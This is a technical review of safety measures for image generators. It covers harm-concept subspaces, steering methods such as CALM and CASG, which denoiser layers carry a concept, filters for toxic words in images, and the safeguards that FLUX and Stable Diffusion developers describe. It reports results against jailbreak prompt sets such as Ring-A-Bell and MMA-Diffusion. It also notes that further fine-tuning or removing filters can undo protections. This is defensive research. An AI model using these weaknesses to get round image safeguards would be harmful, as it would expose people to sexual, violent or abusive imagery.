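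The researchers then measured the overlap between categories. It averaged 0.028 between harm categories, 0.021 between unrelated harmless topics and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds, which served as an example of a coherent family. By this measure, two kinds of harm have hardly more in common than two unrelated harmless topics. However, the researchers subtracted each list's average vector before the comparison. If all unsafe phrases differed from ordinary language by the same shift, the subtraction would remove it, so this test can't rule out such a shared direction.

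Finally, they left out one category, fitted a subspace to the other six, and measured how much of each phrase's squared length fell inside it. The subspace covered the missing category far less than the other six, even when they added more directions. Part of the gap is probably because a subspace fits the phrases used to build it better than new ones.

#### How many directions a list needs

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. It starts from the share pⱼ of the total variation that lies along each main direction:

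effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ × log pⱼ)

If four directions each account for 25%, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the effective rank is exp(0.94) ≈ 2.6, because the first direction dominates.

The 30 phrases in a single harm category had an effective rank of about 22, and the 210 phrases in all seven categories had an effective rank of 187, so no handful of directions accounts for most of the variation among unsafe phrases. However, any sufficiently varied list would score high, and 30 phrases can vary in at most 29 directions around their average, and 210 phrases in at most 209.

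### What broader removal costs

Removing more directions can block more kinds of harmful content, but harmless concepts may lie partly along the same directions. Suppose gore lies along the first of three axes, nudity lies along the second, and "surgery" has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing only the nudity axis leaves "surgery" unchanged but doesn't block gore. Removing both the gore and nudity axes reduces "surgery" to (0, 0, 0.8), so it loses 36% of its squared length.

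To see how close harmless phrases come to unsafe ones, Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe phrases from general harmless ones, such as "waterfall" and "coffee mug". It caught 94.5% of unsafe phrases it had not been trained on and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless ones. But it flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases from nearby topics, including medical emergencies, combat sports, war history and butchery.

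A linear classifier scores every phrase along one direction, so the 94.5% means a single direction separates most unsafe phrases from ordinary vocabulary. That direction is much worse at separating them from harmless phrases about injury or fighting. Some of the 27.0% may reflect ambiguous labels. "Bleeding" is on the unsafe list for self-harm and the harmless list for medical emergencies, and "skinning" is also labeled both ways. In a full prompt, the other words would often make the meaning clear.

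The researchers also removed the pooled subspace from each phrase's vector and checked whether the phrase kept the same nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Phrases from nearby topics lost more neighbours than general harmless phrases, and the losses grew with the number of directions removed. The pattern was similar for two other text encoders, T5 and a larger CLIP model.

### Corrections that work against one another

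In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in generated pictures. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, changing only the description of unwanted content. The table shows how often the outputs were unsafe.

| Content to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.2% | 52.8% |
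| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from sexual content alone nearly solved the problem on sexual prompts, but steering away from all seven categories lost most of the benefit. *When Safety Collides* reports the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, with rates of 7.8% when steering away from sexual content alone and 18.2% when steering away from all categories.

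There is weaker evidence that correcting for one harm can increase another. Steering away from hate raised the rate on sexual prompts by 5 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but made almost no difference on Stable Diffusion 3 (50.2%, against 51.0% without steering). On violent prompts, every correction helped, including those for other categories, so the harms seem to have something in common.

Yongli Xiang and colleagues attribute the dilution to directions that partly cancel. They compare the direction g obtained from the full list with the direction gₖ for one category, using a retention ratio that reduces to a cosine similarity:

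retention ratio = (g · gₖ) / (‖g‖ × ‖gₖ‖)

If two categories have the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4). The retention ratio for the first category is 0.2 / 0.447 = 0.45. Averaging also reduces the push along that category's direction from 1 to 0.2. On sexual prompts, the ratio for sexual content was notably low, and the ratios for all categories changed from step to step.

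SAFREE left 32.6% of pictures from sexual prompts unsafe when it removed only sexual concepts, and 63.0% when it removed all categories. Cancellation may not fully explain this increase. Projecting out a larger set of concepts also removes everything the smaller set would have removed, so nothing can cancel at that stage. The larger set may instead change which tokens SAFREE edits.

### Choosing the correction for each prompt

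If no fixed correction suits every prompt, a safety measure can choose one for each prompt as it arrives. *InGuard* does this with a prompt classifier, so the result depends on the labels the classifier predicts. It can select only one protected character per prompt, even if the scene contains two.

CASG, the method in *When Safety Collides*, needs no classifier. At each denoising step, it computes how the user's prompt and the text for each harm category separately change the denoiser's prediction. It then applies Safe Latent Diffusion only for the category whose change has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's. A version for SAFREE chooses the category whose removal would leave the shortest prompt vector.

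On T2VSafetyBench, a set of risky prompts written for video generators, CASG cut the unsafe-output rate of Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P the rate fell from 12.7% to 10.2%, and FID on harmless captions stayed at about 52. SAFREE improved less, with its unsafe-output rate falling from 41.5% to 37.5% on T2VSafetyBench.

Much of the largest gain depends on the wording of the original list. Replacing its terms with synonyms lowered the rate for ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 14.8%, and CASG then lowered it to 10.6%. CASG also needs an extra prediction for each category at every step, which increased generation time from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. Having the language model GPT-4o choose a category once from the prompt would avoid this extra computation, and doing so gave a rate of 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench. On another set of prompts, however, this method raised the rate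 from 15.7% to 20.1%, while CASG lowered it to 9.8%.

#### Moving towards a harmless counterpart

CALM, the method Park and colleagues propose, can correct for several categories at once. It pairs each unsafe phrase with a harmless counterpart, such as "overdose" with "medicine" and "corpse" with "mannequin". For each pair it calculates

margin = similarity to the unsafe phrase − similarity to the harmless one

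A positive margin counts as evidence for that pair's category. CALM combines the margins within each category and selects up to three categories with a positive score. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the generation unchanged.

For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and harmless vectors and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction q. It then edits only the token vectors h for which q · h + 0.05 × ‖h‖ is positive. With one category selected, the edit is

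new h = h − (q · h + 0.05 × ‖h‖) × q

With q = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), the new vector is (−0.05, 0.8), slightly on the harmless side, whereas ordinary projection would give (0, 0.8). CALM still removes a single direction per category, but it derives that direction from matched pairs and removes it only where the prompt warrants it. During the first 30% of denoising, it also subtracts the part of the prompt's influence that points from the harmless phrases towards the unsafe ones.

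On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a nudity detector flagged 18.2% of the pictures generated with CALM from MMA-Diffusion attack prompts, compared with 60.3% for SAFREE and 96.2% without a defence. FID on ordinary captions barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.7. On I2P, the average unsafe-output rate across the seven categories fell from 37.8% to 15.9%, as judged by a vision-language model. CALM was less effective on FLUX.1, where the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack fell only from 73.4% to 43.0%.

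In a small comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 30 prompts per trial, projecting away one pooled subspace left 45.6% of pictures unsafe, while CALM left 6.7%. The result was the same when CALM could select up to seven categories instead of three, so correcting for several harms together does not necessarily weaken protection. Selecting only one category, as CASG does, can be risky. On Ring-A-Bell, adding CASG to SAFREE raised the share of unsafe pictures from 27.8% to 72.2%, perhaps because adversarial prompts led CASG to select the wrong category.

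CALM depends on its list of pairs, but not on the pairs' exact wording. Lists from two other language models gave unsafe-output rates of 12.2% and 21.3% on MMA-Diffusion prompts. Covering a new kind of harm would require new pairs, and Park and colleagues expect attackers who know the pairs to be harder to stop. The evidence for selectivity consists of vector comparisons, example pictures and scores on everyday captions, none of which measures how often CALM alters a legitimate picture of surgery or boxing.

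### Whether the result applies to the denoiser

The CALM analysis covers only the text encoder, so it applies directly to methods that edit prompt embeddings. The denoiser combines the prompt with the partly formed image and could represent harm differently. For example, phrases about war and surgery may have very different text embeddings but lead to similar visual features for blood.

In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report that one direction is enough inside the diffusion transformers of video generators, which also work on latents. They generated videos from risky prompts, used a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and derived the direction from the denoiser's activations. Adding it during the first half of denoising raised the average share of safe videos across nine models from 51% to 74% on one benchmark and from 25% to 46% on another. A similar correction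 to one model's noisy latent did not improve safety and badly damaged the videos.

Kundu and colleagues also report that the direction captures about 68% of the safety-relevant variance. This does not establish that harm has only one dimension, because with two labels their published formula can yield only one direction, the difference between the average safe and the average unsafe activation. That direction can help on a mixed set of prompts even if each category of harm has its own. They measured video quality only on risky prompts, so the results do not show what the correction does to harmless ones.

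*Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) argues that no single direction is adequate, but its results for Z-Image support this only weakly. Adding a fixed vector to the activations cut the unsafe-output rate from 33.9% to 9.6%, and a non-linear correction cut it to 7.0%. On 230 test prompts, the two methods differed by six images, and their CLIP scores were almost the same. The non-linear correction reduced the rate to 2.2% when applied to the text encoder alone but had no benefit when applied to the denoiser alone (35.7%), so the comparison gives little evidence about the denoiser.

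In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing coverage there. They trained sparse autoencoders on six I2P categories and tried to reduce sexual content, the seventh. Steering the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1-dev with these features gave an unsafe-output rate of 16.2% on sexual prompts, compared with 16.5% without steering. The rate fell to 11.8% after they adapted the autoencoder's decoder with examples of sexual content. The small effect before adaptation resembles the poor transfer in the text encoder, although a sparse autoencoder uses many features rather than one direction.

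A direct test would repeat the experiment that leaves out one category, but inside an image denoiser and with labels on finished pictures instead of phrases. Researchers would fit one direction to six categories and use it to steer prompts from the seventh. They would then fit a second direction to the seventh category alone and apply it at the same layer, steps and strength. For each direction, they would count the unsafe pictures it prevented and the harmless pictures of surgery, boxing or war memorials it altered. If the shared direction prevented nearly as many unsafe pictures without altering more harmless ones, a single correction could work in the denoiser even though it fails in the text encoder.

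## Which layers of the denoiser carry a harmful concept?

Anyone who edits or steers the denoiser has to choose which layers to change. If only a few layers carry a concept such as nudity or Van Gogh's style, an operator can edit those and leave the rest of the generator alone. If the concept is spread across most of the network, editing a few layers will miss part of it, while editing many will damage pictures that don't contain it. Researchers have tried to find which layers carry a concept by interfering with a few at a time and comparing the resulting pictures.

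### Restoring a layer or swapping its prompt

Take the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh". To find out which part of Stable Diffusion supplies the style, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture normally, and the researchers save the activations of every layer.
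2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy one layer's saved activations back in at every denoising step.

If restoring one layer brings the style back to a corrupted picture, that layer can supply the style without help from the others. The layer's effect is the resulting gain in CLIP score. Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20, restoring layer A raises the score to 0.29, and restoring layer B raises it to 0.21. The effects are 0.09 and 0.01, so layer A carries the style and layer B does not.

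Prompt replacement locates a concept by giving a few of the denoiser's cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave most of the layers a prompt for a house in the style of Van Gogh and a small group of them the prompt "a painting". If the house loses its Van Gogh look, that group controls the style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the prompt in layers 8 and 9 was enough to remove the style.

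The search covers only groups of adjacent layers because there are too many other combinations. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 68 groups of three adjacent layers but 54,740 groups of any three. The method can therefore miss a concept that depends on layers far apart.

### Early results for U-Nets

Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to find a single decisive place in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the relevant phrase. This place was the same for objects, styles, colours and actions. They removed a style or object in under a second by calculating new weights for one matrix in that layer. The same edit at other layers of the text encoder had no useful effect.

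Many layers of the U-Net could restore a concept, and the layers that could do so varied with the kind of concept. For example, the first self-attention layer could restore a style, but not an object, a colour or an action. Most cross-attention layers had little effect in this test, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

In their 2024 study, Basu and colleagues found no single decisive place in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd IF, so the text-encoder result did not carry over to these newer models. Using prompt replacement, they still found small groups of controlling layers in the U-Net. In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people checked pairs of pictures from several models and confirmed that the replacement had changed the intended attribute in 93% of cases.

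DeepFloyd IF was an exception. Its controlling layers depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". Editing the weights of these layers failed, even though giving them a different prompt had worked. Basu and colleagues attribute this failure to the text encoder, which spreads a phrase's meaning over later tokens, whereas their edit applied only to the phrase's last token.

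Neither study looked for nudity or violence, so the results say little directly about harmful content.

### Components within a cross-attention layer

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did examine nudity, and they used a smaller unit than a layer. In each attention head, the value and output matrices determine what the prompt tokens add to the image features. Bae and colleagues multiplied these two matrices together and split the product W into components:

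W = Σ σᵢ × uᵢ × vᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is a direction in the prompt embedding, vᵢ is the direction it produces in the image features, and σᵢ is the strength of the connection. To find the components that carry a concept, the researchers compared the average embedding of a prompt that includes it, c₁, with that of a similar prompt that doesn't, c₀:

contribution of component i = σᵢ × (c₁ · uᵢ − c₀ · uᵢ)

Suppose one component has a strength of 2 and its two products are 0.5 and 0.1. It contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Another component has a strength of 5, but its products are 0.30 and 0.28, so it contributes only 5 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.1. The strongest components are therefore not necessarily the relevant ones, and in the experiments the relevant ones had a wide range of strengths.

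The method ranks the components of all heads by the size of their contribution and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero, without training. The next table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after Bae and colleagues removed the top 20%.

| Prompts | No safety measure | Top 20% of components removed | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
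| I2P | 25.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.1% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| P4D | 69.8% | 18.5% | 11.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell (K16 version) | 97.9% | 41.1% | 19.0% |

The large reductions confirm that these components help to produce nudity. They are weaker evidence that nudity occupies a "low-dimensional" subspace, as Bae and colleagues describe it, because a fifth of all components is a large share and removing more than 30% could degrade images generally.

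Different concepts mostly used different components, although the styles of Van Gogh and Monet shared more components than unrelated concepts did. When the researchers switched off everything except the components for a style, the model produced the style's patterns without a scene. The components for nudity alone produced whole human figures, so they may also carry information about people in general.

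### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

In diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1, the text tokens change from block to block, so researchers cannot simply hand a new prompt embedding to a block in the middle. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a method that works for these models too. It first measures how much each text token adds to the image tokens in every block. For text token j and image token i, the contribution is

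‖Σₕ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ × W_O‖

where the sum runs over the attention heads h, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the text token's value vector and W_O is the head's output matrix. With a single head, a token that receives a weight of 0.3 and writes a vector of length 2 contributes 0.6. A token with twice the weight but a vector of length 0.5 contributes only 0.3. Attention weights alone would rank these two tokens the wrong way round.

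The researchers average the contributions over many prompts and seeds, then select the blocks with the highest values. To check the selection in FLUX.1, they run the model once with a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and once with "a character walking through a desert". They then replace the first run's text tokens with the second run's in the selected blocks. If Batman disappears from the image, the selected blocks controlled his appearance.

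The number of blocks that carried a concept depended on the model and the kind of concept. In SANA, a few of the 10 blocks carried most concepts, while in PixArt-α, concepts were more spread out across the 28 blocks. In FLUX.1, replacing the text in two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Landmarks and celebrities also depended on fewer blocks than animals did.

Even concepts of the same kind differed in how many blocks had to be changed to remove them. In PixArt-α, replacing the text in four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Simple, abstract styles may need fewer blocks than detailed ones, but this pattern comes from GPT-4o, which was given the lists of artists, and nobody rated the styles independently.

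Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search over groups of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The ranking was about 28 times faster and lowered a style-similarity score by 0.070, compared with 0.081 for the exhaustive search. It is a useful shortcut, but it does not always find the most influential blocks.

#### What targeted editing gains

To test whether the ranking was useful in practice, the researchers erased the styles of 30 artists from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only five of its 28 blocks. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It also did less damage to related styles and overall picture quality, ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

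The savings in time and memory are modest, so the smaller side effects are the better argument for targeted editing. However, the experiment measured removal by using CLIP to compare pictures with the artist's name. Lu and colleagues showed that good results with ordinary prompts are weak evidence about whether someone could bring the concept back.

### Comparing positions in FLUX.1

SafeDIG, the sparse-autoencoder method that Xue and colleagues published in May 2026, allows a more direct comparison for harmful content. They adapted their autoencoders to sexual content, as described in the previous section, at each of three positions in FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the results after adaptation. A picture counts as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

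| Steering position | Unsafe pictures, all categories | Unsafe pictures, sexual prompts | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten | FID change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.7% | 16.5% | 54.0% | – |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 12.9% | 56.0% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream block | 18.9% | 11.8% | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream block | 24.4% | 14.7% | 60.1% | 11.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the double-stream blocks are the best place to steer. They argue that harmful meanings begin to combine with the image in these blocks, while the later single-stream blocks are too closely involved in rendering fine detail.

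Evidence on which layers carry a harmful concept is limited. Intervening at the text encoder gave almost three quarters of the reduction in unsafe pictures with less than a quarter of the FID change. Before the researchers adapted the autoencoders to sexual content, the text encoder was also the best position, at 19.7%, and the double-stream block was the worst, at 24.3%. When they adapted the autoencoders to violence instead, the two positions were nearly equal on violent prompts, at 17.7% for the text encoder and 17.9% for the double-stream block.

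The researchers also tested only one denoiser block of each type, the last of the 19 double-stream blocks and the last of the 38 single-stream blocks, and generated pictures of only 256 × 256 pixels. The results may reflect those two blocks more than the two types.

When a user generates ten pictures from one prompt, steering at any of the three positions left the chance of at least one unsafe picture the same or raised it. The complete SafeDIG system uses a score computed before training to choose the position and whether to pull activations towards the autoencoder's reconstruction or push them away from harmful features. It reduced the share of unsafe pictures to 11.5% and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture to 38.0%. Its gain over fixed steering in the double-stream block is larger than any difference between the three positions, so the way a method steers may matter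 as much as the position it steers at.

Methods developed for older generators can even increase unsafe output in newer ones. In the same tests, SAFREE, which edits the prompt embedding, raised the unsafe-output rate on FLUX.1-dev from 24.7% to 30.1%. Xue and colleagues' adaptation of SAFREE left sexual terms out of its concept list, but the rate rose in all seven categories, including the six the list covered. The same version lowered the rate from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, another diffusion transformer.

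### Offensive words inside pictures

A slur on a shop sign is a useful test case for localisation because software can read the word in the generated image, and researchers can change it without changing the rest of the scene.

In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear in an image. They saved the keys and values that one prompt produced in a layer, then inserted them while the model generated an image from another prompt. Only three of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers and one of Stable Diffusion 3's 24 attention layers strongly affected the words. The matrices that produce the keys and values in those layers hold less than 1% of each model's parameters.

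These layers are also specialised. When the inserted prompt changed both the word and the scene, the picture showed the new word in the original scene.

#### Detectors and steering methods miss the words

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* tested three kinds of detector on pictures that contained offensive words. The table shows the share of pictures each one flagged.

| Detector | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
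|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-headed detector, trained on unsafe scenes | 6.6% | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 27.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Text recognition followed by a toxicity classifier | 49.7% | 76.4% | 90.8% |

The detectors for visual scenes missed more than half of each model's pictures. Reading the words in the pictures worked better, but a small spelling mistake can hide a word from the software while people still recognise it. A phrase's meaning can also depend on the picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* gives the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital sign but elsewhere can be a sexual remark about an ethnic group.

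Safe Latent Diffusion, a steering method designed for visual scenes, does no better. When it was used with Stable Diffusion 3 on offensive prompts, the words in the pictures had an average toxicity score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staniszewski and colleagues reduced this to 0.02 by giving the layer that draws text a version of the prompt with a harmless word in place of the offensive one. Replacing the prompt in every layer reduced toxicity equally well but changed the rest of the picture more. Both methods require the operator to recognise first that the prompt is offensive.

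#### Tuning only the text-drawing layers

For models that anyone can download, *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* proposes changing the weights instead. The researchers made pairs of pictures that differ only in one word, offensive in the first and harmless in the second. They then trained the model to produce the harmless version from the offensive prompt, changing only the text-drawing layers. They trained on 337 offensive words and tested on 100 others.

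The effect was measured as the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the picture into the requested word. For example, "puzle" is one change away from "puzzle". After training, a higher number is better for offensive words and a lower one for harmless words.

On Stable Diffusion 3, training the text-drawing layers raised the average for offensive words by 3.63, from 1.84 to 5.47. The same training on all the joint attention layers raised it by only 0.49. Training the CLIP text encoder, the approach in another version of the paper, was also consistently less effective than training the text-drawing layers.

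But the method also degraded harmless words, whose average rose from 2.27 to 4.34. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 78.7% to 26.6%. Recognition of harmless words fell from 83.4% to 55.4%, so an operator who adopted this method would lose about a third of the legible harmless text.

This side effect is understandable because the selected layers help to draw all words. Finding them shows a developer where to change how the model draws text, but not where it distinguishes a slur from a street name. The model has to learn that distinction through training, and it did so only partly. The training was still more selective than AURA, a method that weakens neurons associated with toxic language. AURA increased the number of changes by 2.56 for offensive words and by 2.20 for harmless ones.

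### Controlling a concept and storing it

A layer can control a concept without storing it. It controls the concept if changing its input or activations determines whether the concept appears. It stores the concept if its parameters contain the information about what the concept looks like. When the model generates a stop sign, for example, one layer might take the word "STOP" from the prompt and pass it on, while other layers hold the shapes of the letters. Replacing the word in that layer would change the text on the sign, even though the layer doesn't store the letter shapes.

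Prompt replacement can find only layers that take the prompt as input, so it would miss a convolutional layer that stores the look of Van Gogh's brushstrokes. Causal tracing can test any layer, but it shows which layers are sufficient to restore a concept, while prompt replacement shows which layers are necessary for it.

The two methods can therefore give different results for the same network. Suppose a style appears only if layers A and B both receive the artist's name. Restoring either layer alone will not bring the style back, so causal tracing identifies neither, but replacing the prompt in either layer removes the style. If one of the two layers is enough, restoring either brings the style back, but replacing the prompt in only one does not remove it. This may be why cross-attention layers seemed unimportant in the 2023 study and decisive in the 2024 one.

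Concept erasure provides some evidence that the parts of a model that control whether a concept appears are separate from the parts that store it. In the recovery tests by Lu and colleagues, erased concepts came back about twice as often when ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers as when it had changed the U-Net more broadly. The narrower edit seems to have blocked the usual route to the concept without destroying much of what the denoiser had learned about it. Edits to the text encoder are even clearer evidence, because they can remove a style from the pictures without changing any of the denoiser's parameters.

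A successful edit at the selected layers does not prove that those layers carry the concept. When Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned five blocks to remove a style, the blocks may have lost the style or just stopped responding to the artist's name.

Testing the edited denoiser without text could show whether the edited layers stored Van Gogh's style or only controlled it. Researchers could add noise to a real Van Gogh painting, give the denoiser an empty prompt and see how well it restores the brushwork. If it does as well as the original model, the edited layers only controlled the style. If it does worse, the researchers would need to make an equally large edit at other layers to rule out general damage.

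Another approach would be to create a case where the concept's location is known. Zarei and colleagues note that the field has no ground truth for where a model stores a concept, and they suggest building test sets that provide one. One of their own experiments comes close. They taught PixArt-α to draw specific new subjects, such as one person's dog, by training only nine of its 28 blocks, so whatever the model learned about that dog must be in those nine. If causal tracing or prompt replacement pointed to other blocks, it would be finding where the concept is controlled rather than where it is stored.

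A model taught to draw a new dog relies on what it has already learned about dogs, and harmful content could depend even more on earlier learning. A denoiser that has learned skin, anatomy and poses from harmless pictures may be able to combine them into a naked figure, in which case no group of layers stores nudity separately.

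## Which safeguards hold when the pipeline changes or someone else runs it

Safeguards may not last, even when developers have skillfully edited the layers that carry a concept. Other people may run the generator without its filters, train it further or replace it with one built from different parts.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

In a hosted service, users send prompts and pictures to a company's servers and receive finished pictures. The company runs every stage, so it can act at any intervention point and quickly replace a measure that fails. With downloadable weights, whoever runs the model chooses which components to run alongside it, so a separate check protects people only while that person keeps it in place.

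Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, also notes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that people can modify downloaded models or combine them with other systems. If someone discovers a weakness after release, the company cannot withdraw every copy.

The example code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card of a 32-billion-parameter generator, runs the denoiser and decoder on the user's own computer but gets the prompt embedding from a remote server. The server's operator could check the prompt but would never receive the image. Companies can also license FLUX weights, fine-tune them on their own data and run them on their own machines, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Black Forest Labs then has to rely on a contract for safeguards that it could enforce technically in a hosted service. For example, its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*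 require customers who run a [dev] model either to filter content or to review the outputs.

Operators can run the same weights in different pipelines. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model that people can download or use through the company's service. The service adds prompt upsampling, which expands the user's request, and pixel restoration, which keeps the unedited regions of an uploaded picture unchanged. If the service copies those regions straight from the upload, they would lack any watermark that the decoder adds.

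### What the developers say they do

The table lists the safety measures that two developers describe, sorted by where they act. The entries for FLUX.2 come from its developer's model card and article on misuse. Those for Stability AI, the company behind recent versions of Stable Diffusion, come mostly from its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025.

| Where the measure acts | Black Forest Labs (FLUX.2) | Stability AI |
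|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters for nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material | Classifiers for sexual content; a search of part of the data for known abuse images |
| Weights | Several rounds of fine-tuning against abuse imagery and intimate pictures of real people made without their consent | Fine-tuning and LoRAs (small sets of additional weights) |
| Supplied code or documentation | Filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content; an example watermark | Advice to developers to add their own measures |
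| Hosted service | Filters on prompts, uploads and outputs; signed metadata | Filters on prompts and uploads; human review; signed metadata |

Only the first two rows describe changes to the model itself. Filtering the training data leaves no separate component to remove, although someone can still train the model on the missing material later. Safety fine-tuning also changes the weights, but further training can weaken its effect, as the tests of concept erasure showed.

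The rows also cover different kinds of content. The data filters and fine-tuning that Black Forest Labs describes concern sexual material, while its filters for hate, gore and self-harm run on the hosted service. Results in *InGuard* fit this pattern. Without any added safety measure, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B produced pornographic pictures for 30.5% of sexual prompts, compared with 47% to 77% for the other four generators. But all five produced gore for at least 72% of gore prompts.

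#### Tests of the released weights

Black Forest Labs commissioned a company called Cinder to test whether its models would generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures. The prompts included direct requests, coded requests, and attempts to build a forbidden picture from individually harmless features. Human labellers judged the outputs.

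The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight generators, including models from Alibaba and Tencent. Fine-tuning had removed 77% to 98% of the failures found in earlier checkpoints. Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX.2, reports each model's failure rate only relative to the worst one, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the absolute rates are unknown. It also acknowledges that the tests could not measure how well the protection withstands further fine-tuning, though it expects its models to be harder to retrain in ways that undo the protection.

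Its advantage in the *InGuard* tests was much smaller, a factor of about two. Both results can be right, because *InGuard* counted any pornographic picture, whereas Cinder looked for two kinds of content that Black Forest Labs had specifically trained its models to avoid.

Stability AI also tests its models before release, using prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a substitute for prompts about child abuse. It reports that none of the models it released in the period showed a related problem. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, the company tested that model mainly in English, so it is unclear how the model responds to other languages.

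The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes seven stages of data filtering, covering duplicates, image quality and the match between pictures and captions, among other things. The behaviour of the released weights is better evidence than a description of the training data. In *InGuard*, Alibaba's own safety team found that Qwen-Image-2512, without a guard, produced pornographic pictures for 52% of sexual prompts.

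#### Obligations on the people who run the model

A developer that cannot enforce the use of a filter can still require it in the model's licence. The FLUX.2 [dev] licence requires anyone who uses the model to run filters or have people review the content, and the company says it may contact known users at random to check that they comply.

The requirement does not cover the whole family. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* explains that filters or manual review are mandatory for the 9-billion-parameter klein models but only encouraged for the 4-billion-parameter ones. The smaller models have a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and run on ordinary gaming hardware. They are also popular, with both model cards listing well over 200,000 downloads in a single month.

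NVIDIA, which offers a Black Forest Labs model on its platform, tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Responsibility for these safeguards can thus pass from the developer to a host and then to the host's customers.

The promises about hosted services vary in strength too. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025) commits the company to moderating unlawful content on its service "when law requires". In the card for the 4-billion-parameter model, the company says it "may apply" multiple filters, and in the card for FLUX.2 [dev], it says it does apply them to FLUX.2 [pro], a hosted model. None of these policy statements includes a measure of how much harmful content the filters miss.

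Stability AI attaches signed metadata to pictures from its service to identify them as generated, but it had not built provenance marks into its openly released models. It reports that other kinds of watermark degraded its pictures.

### Checks inside and outside the pipeline

An operator who controls every stage still has to decide where to put the checks. *InGuard* compared two complete systems on 10,000 requests, one with checks outside the generator and one with checks inside it. The outside system uses a separate language model to check the prompt and classifies the finished picture. The inside system classifies and edits the prompt embedding, then checks the clean-latent estimate partway through denoising. The comparison counted blocked requests as safe.

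| Generator | Safe, no guard | Safe, outside checks | Safe, inside checks | Benign disturbance, outside | Benign disturbance, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

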